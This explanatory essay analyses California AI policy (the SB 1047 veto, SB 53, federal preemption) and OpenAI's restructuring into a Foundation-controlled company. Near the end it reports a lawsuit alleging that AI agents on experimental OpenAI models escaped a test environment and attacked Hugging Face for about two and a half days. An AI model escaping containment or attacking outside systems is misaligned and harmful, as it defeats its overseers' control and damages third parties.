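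In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress, but he objected that model size was the wrong test. He said smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security". It would also apply strict standards to a large model even when someone used it for something basic.

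Newsom therefore saw a central flaw in the narrow scope that Kloczko had offered as reassurance. Newsom was right that size is a crude measure of danger, but that is a better reason to cover more models or improve the test than to leave the largest models without any safety law. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and adds a test based on the developer's revenue, so it is hard to believe that size alone explains the veto. Kloczko did not take up this argument. His post after the veto dealt mostly with other bills Newsom had rejected, and its short passage on SB 1047 focused on who had opposed it.

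### Did lobbying kill it?

Before the veto, in Consumer Watchdog's *Will Newsom Sign These Tech Bills?*, Kloczko described connections between the bill's opponents and the governor. Citing Fast Company, he reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired Axiom Advisors to lobby against SB 1047. Axiom's leader, Jason Kinney, hosted the birthday dinner at the French Laundry that Newsom attended against his own Covid-19 guidelines. Axiom said Kinney had since put up a firewall between his work for Newsom and the firm's clients.

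Kloczko also looked at donations to the members of Congress who urged Newsom to veto the bill. Using an analysis by The American Prospect, he wrote that tech and software companies accounted for nearly half of the top 20 career donation totals for Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna.

After the veto he turned to four other bills that Newsom had rejected:

- AB 1949 would have required consent before businesses collected or sold children's data.
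- AB 2286 would have required a human safety driver in heavy autonomous trucks.
- AB 3048 would have made browsers offer a single setting for opting out of data sales.
- AB 3061 would have made companies report driverless-car collisions and the state publish the reports.

TechNet, the trade association, had opposed all four as well as SB 1047, and Kloczko concluded that Newsom had "joined their team".

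This evidence shows that the opponents were organised and had good access to the governor, but not that they changed his mind. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented Silicon Valley, where tech companies are major employers as well as the obvious donors, so the three might have opposed the bill without the donations. They were only three of the eight House members who signed the letter to Newsom, according to the House Science Committee Democrats. Kloczko gave no donation figures for the other five, or for politicians who supported the bill.

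The TechNet pattern has a similar problem. Kloczko started with bills that Newsom vetoed and found that TechNet had opposed them. To know whether its opposition mattered, we would also need to know how many bills Newsom signed despite TechNet's opposition. Newsom had just announced 17 new AI laws, but Kloczko didn't say whether TechNet had opposed any of them.

Kloczko was more persuasive when he checked the governor's reasons. Newsom rejected AB 3048 partly because, he said, most browsers already offered an opt-out setting or a plug-in that did the same job. Kloczko replied that Chrome, Safari and Edge, which together had nearly 90 percent of the market, had no such setting, and that Safari did not accept the plug-in either. If Kloczko was right, Newsom's explanation was wrong regardless of who had lobbied him.

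Anthropic is the clearest case of corporate influence on SB 1047. It asked in writing for specific changes, and many of them appeared in the bill within weeks. These changes weakened the bill without killing it, and made Anthropic more favourable to it.

### SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Kloczko dismissed the group as consisting of a professor who had opposed the bill and had her own AI start-up. He apparently meant Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

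The new law is mostly about disclosure. The comparison below draws on the text of SB 1047 and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
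| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but a report on each new model |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

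SB 1047 allowed much larger penalties than SB 53. If a company spent $1 billion on computing power for a model, its first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $100 million. But SB 1047 reserved its large penalties for harm or imminent danger, while SB 53 allows fines for failing to publish a document or follow the company's own framework, even if no one is hurt. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group complained that SB 53 could cost a company $1 million for a "possible paperwork error".

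The larger weakness is that developers decide what their frameworks contain, so a company can comply with the law by setting itself a low standard and meeting it. Anthropic had warned Newsom about this in 2024, writing that transparency alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. It supported SB 53 anyway, saying the law would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did. SB 53 also includes several things Anthropic had wanted in 2024, such as the 15-day reporting deadline and whistleblower protections that exclude contractors.

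Kloczko described SB 1047 as a way to hold companies to their promises, a description that fits SB 53 better. It is unknown whether he would think SB 53 good enough. The Assembly committee's analysis does not list Consumer Watchdog as a supporter or an opponent, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Consumer Watchdog also did not sign a letter that Encode (2025), a youth-led AI policy group, and other organisations sent Newsom in September 2025. The letter made the same argument from social media that Kloczko had made for SB 1047. His known work on AI policy in 2025 concerned the privacy agency's rules and surveillance pricing.

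### Federal preemption

The main threat to SB 53 comes from the federal government. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a measure that would have withheld broadband funding from states that regulated AI, according to Common Dreams. Republicans tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill that December and failed again, LAist reported. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. It directs the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to take action against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*).

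An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The administration needs a court to rule against the law, or Congress to override it. As of late 2026, Congress has apparently not passed a general law to do so, and SB 53 is still law. SB 53 leaves room for a national standard, because the state's emergency services office can accept compliance with federal rules that are at least as strict.

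Kloczko has made no known statement on any of this. His author page at Consumer Watchdog lists nothing about the executive order from December 2025 to early September 2026. His 2023 and 2024 posts on preemption were about federal privacy bills that threatened California's privacy law. Someone could want to protect that law and still prefer a single national standard for frontier models, so the posts don't show what he thinks about SB 53.

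## What is the case against OpenAI's restructuring, and where does Kloczko stand?

Kloczko has made no known statement on OpenAI's restructuring, and Consumer Watchdog did not sign the April 2025 petition against it. The campaign came from other organisations, including Public Citizen and a coalition of California foundations, unions and civic groups.

These critics say OpenAI built its technology with the money and tax advantages of a charity and then let private investors take most of the gains. Under a settlement in October 2025, the charity kept legal control of the company and received a stake worth $130 billion. That addresses much of the critics' case, but not their complaint about independence, because nearly the same people govern the charity and the company.

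### From charity to public benefit corporation

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its founding certificate described its property as "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. In 2019, OpenAI moved its staff and research into a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money than donors would give. Investors could earn capped returns, and the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary.

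That control failed in November 2023, when the board fired Altman, the chief executive, and investors and employees forced it to take him back within days. Most of the directors who had fired him then left the board.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and have a public benefit corporation run the business. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had promised OpenAI tens of billions of dollars on the condition that it become a for-profit, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

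Some of the opposition came from rivals. Musk, who by then had his own AI company, sued to block the change. According to The Markup (2025), Meta told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the restructuring could have "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" because start-ups could have a charity's tax status until they began making money. The argument is reasonable even though Meta stood to gain from it.

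Assemblymember Diane Papan's AB 501 would have blocked the conversion. In April 2025 she replaced its entire text with a measure on aircraft liens, a practice legislators call "gut and amend". Campaigners objected, but the decision on the conversion now lay mainly with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Both accepted a revised plan on 28 October, on these main terms:

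- The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26 percent of the company. At $130 billion, that stake implied a value of $500 billion for the whole business.
- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can stop the company from releasing a model.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
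- The Foundation had a year to add another director who did not also sit on the company's board.

### Are the assets still in charitable use?

The critics' legal argument starts from the rule that a charity's assets must stay in charitable use. The coalition made this point in January 2025 in its *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025) and developed it that April in the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). According to the petition, the 2019 transfer to the subsidiary was lawful only because the nonprofit's board stayed in control, so removing that control would break that condition.

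OpenAI (2025) replied in May that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". It said the nonprofit already controlled the company and would continue to do so. This answered the coalition's main complaint well, but only because OpenAI had dropped the December plan ten days earlier.

The petition is less convincing on open source, which means publishing software freely for others to use and change. It says OpenAI illegally diverted charitable assets when it removed open-source research from its stated purpose. But the original certificate committed OpenAI only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". That wording gave OpenAI wide discretion to keep a model private, and the petition acknowledges there are reasons to worry about releasing powerful AI openly.

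### Did the public get full value?

The coalition also argued that the public was owed the full value of the charity's assets, including its right to control OpenAI. It wanted a valuation of at least $97.4 billion, the amount Musk and other investors had bid. The Foundation's stake is worth more than that on paper, and the Foundation also kept control of OpenAI.

Whether this was a fair exchange depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. According to the petition's figures, the nonprofit would have received no profits for years under the old arrangement, then 2 percent until a $92 billion cap was reached. If OpenAI paid out $10 billion in profits while the 2 percent share applied, the nonprofit would have received $200 million. With a 26 percent stake, it would receive $2.6 billion.

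But under the old structure, all returns above investors' caps would have gone to the nonprofit. The new structure has no caps, and the Foundation gets only what its shares earn. The new deal is therefore better for the Foundation if OpenAI becomes an ordinary, very profitable company, but could be much worse if it becomes as valuable as its founders hoped. OpenAI partly dealt with this by promising the Foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

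### Is the Foundation independent?

The critics' best argument is that the charity's legal control means little if it cannot use that control against the company's wishes. Public Citizen told Bonta that the for-profit had in practice controlled the nonprofit since Altman's return in 2023. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, called OpenAI's revised plan of May 2025 "effectively a commitment to maintain the status quo".

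The settlement gives the Foundation stronger written powers but doesn't require it to have a separate board. As of October 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the deal. The exceptions were Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed in September, about six weeks before the deadline.

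The Foundation's safety committee could block the release of a model it thought dangerous. But nine of the Foundation's 11 board members would also be directors of the company that wanted to release it. They might still put safety first, as the settlement requires, but an outside board would find that easier.

The critics disagreed on a remedy. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* focused on keeping the nonprofit in control of the company. Former OpenAI employees were among its signatories, according to Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. The coalition wanted OpenAI's charitable assets moved to independent charities, and Public Citizen wanted the nonprofit dissolved and its money given to others. Keeping the nonprofit in control addressed the signatories' concerns much more than those of the other two groups.

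### The Blue Cross precedent

The coalition based its remedy on the health conversions of the 1990s. The best known is that of Blue Cross of California. In 1993 Blue Cross, then a nonprofit insurer, moved most of its business into a new for-profit company called WellPoint and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. Blue Cross kept the rest and was still legally a nonprofit, so it argued that it had not converted and did not have to hand over its assets to charity.

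State regulators disagreed. Their 1996 settlement sent more than $3 billion to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Almost 30 years later, the California Endowment signed the petition against OpenAI.

The Blue Cross case shows that a nonprofit can keep its legal form and most of the shares while its business becomes commercial in practice. It also shows that California can make a company pay billions of dollars to charities it does not run. The petition credits the attorney general with protecting the money in the health conversions, but the Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans, led the Blue Cross case.

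The precedent is a weaker guide to what should happen to control. The California Endowment can pay for clinics without running an insurance company, but a charity set up to make AI safe has more reason to want a say over the company building it. An independent foundation with $130 billion but no such say could not stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. The petitioners asked for the value of control to be counted, but money is a poor substitute if the charity needs control to do its job. It would have been better to copy the precedent's independent boards and leave the Foundation's voting rights in place.

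### The dispute since the settlement

Critics objected to the deal immediately. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), experts and advocates said the company could still end up in control. Bonta had approved the deal after "a heavy lobbying campaign", according to Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025).

About two months later, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo had personal stakes in Cerebras, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta to investigate. OpenAI needs enormous numbers of chips, so the contract may have been sensible and fairly priced, but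 an independent board would be better placed to check.

In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked Bonta to revisit the whole settlement, citing evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Some people on the investors' side worry instead that the Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's board, could put its mission first. A July commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that anyone who bought shares when OpenAI went public could lose money as a result. Critics of the restructuring would be glad to see the Foundation use its power that way, but they doubt that it will.

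A more serious test came that July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California investigated, and in November it sued both the Foundation and OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

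Bonta brought the case under unfair competition and nuisance law, so it does not directly challenge the restructuring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. If the allegations are true, the Foundation's safety committee either did not know how weak the company's precautions were or failed to get them fixed. The committee's power to block a release would not have been enough, because OpenAI was still testing the models internally.

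After the attack, OpenAI urged Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. SB 1047 had included both, and OpenAI had opposed it.
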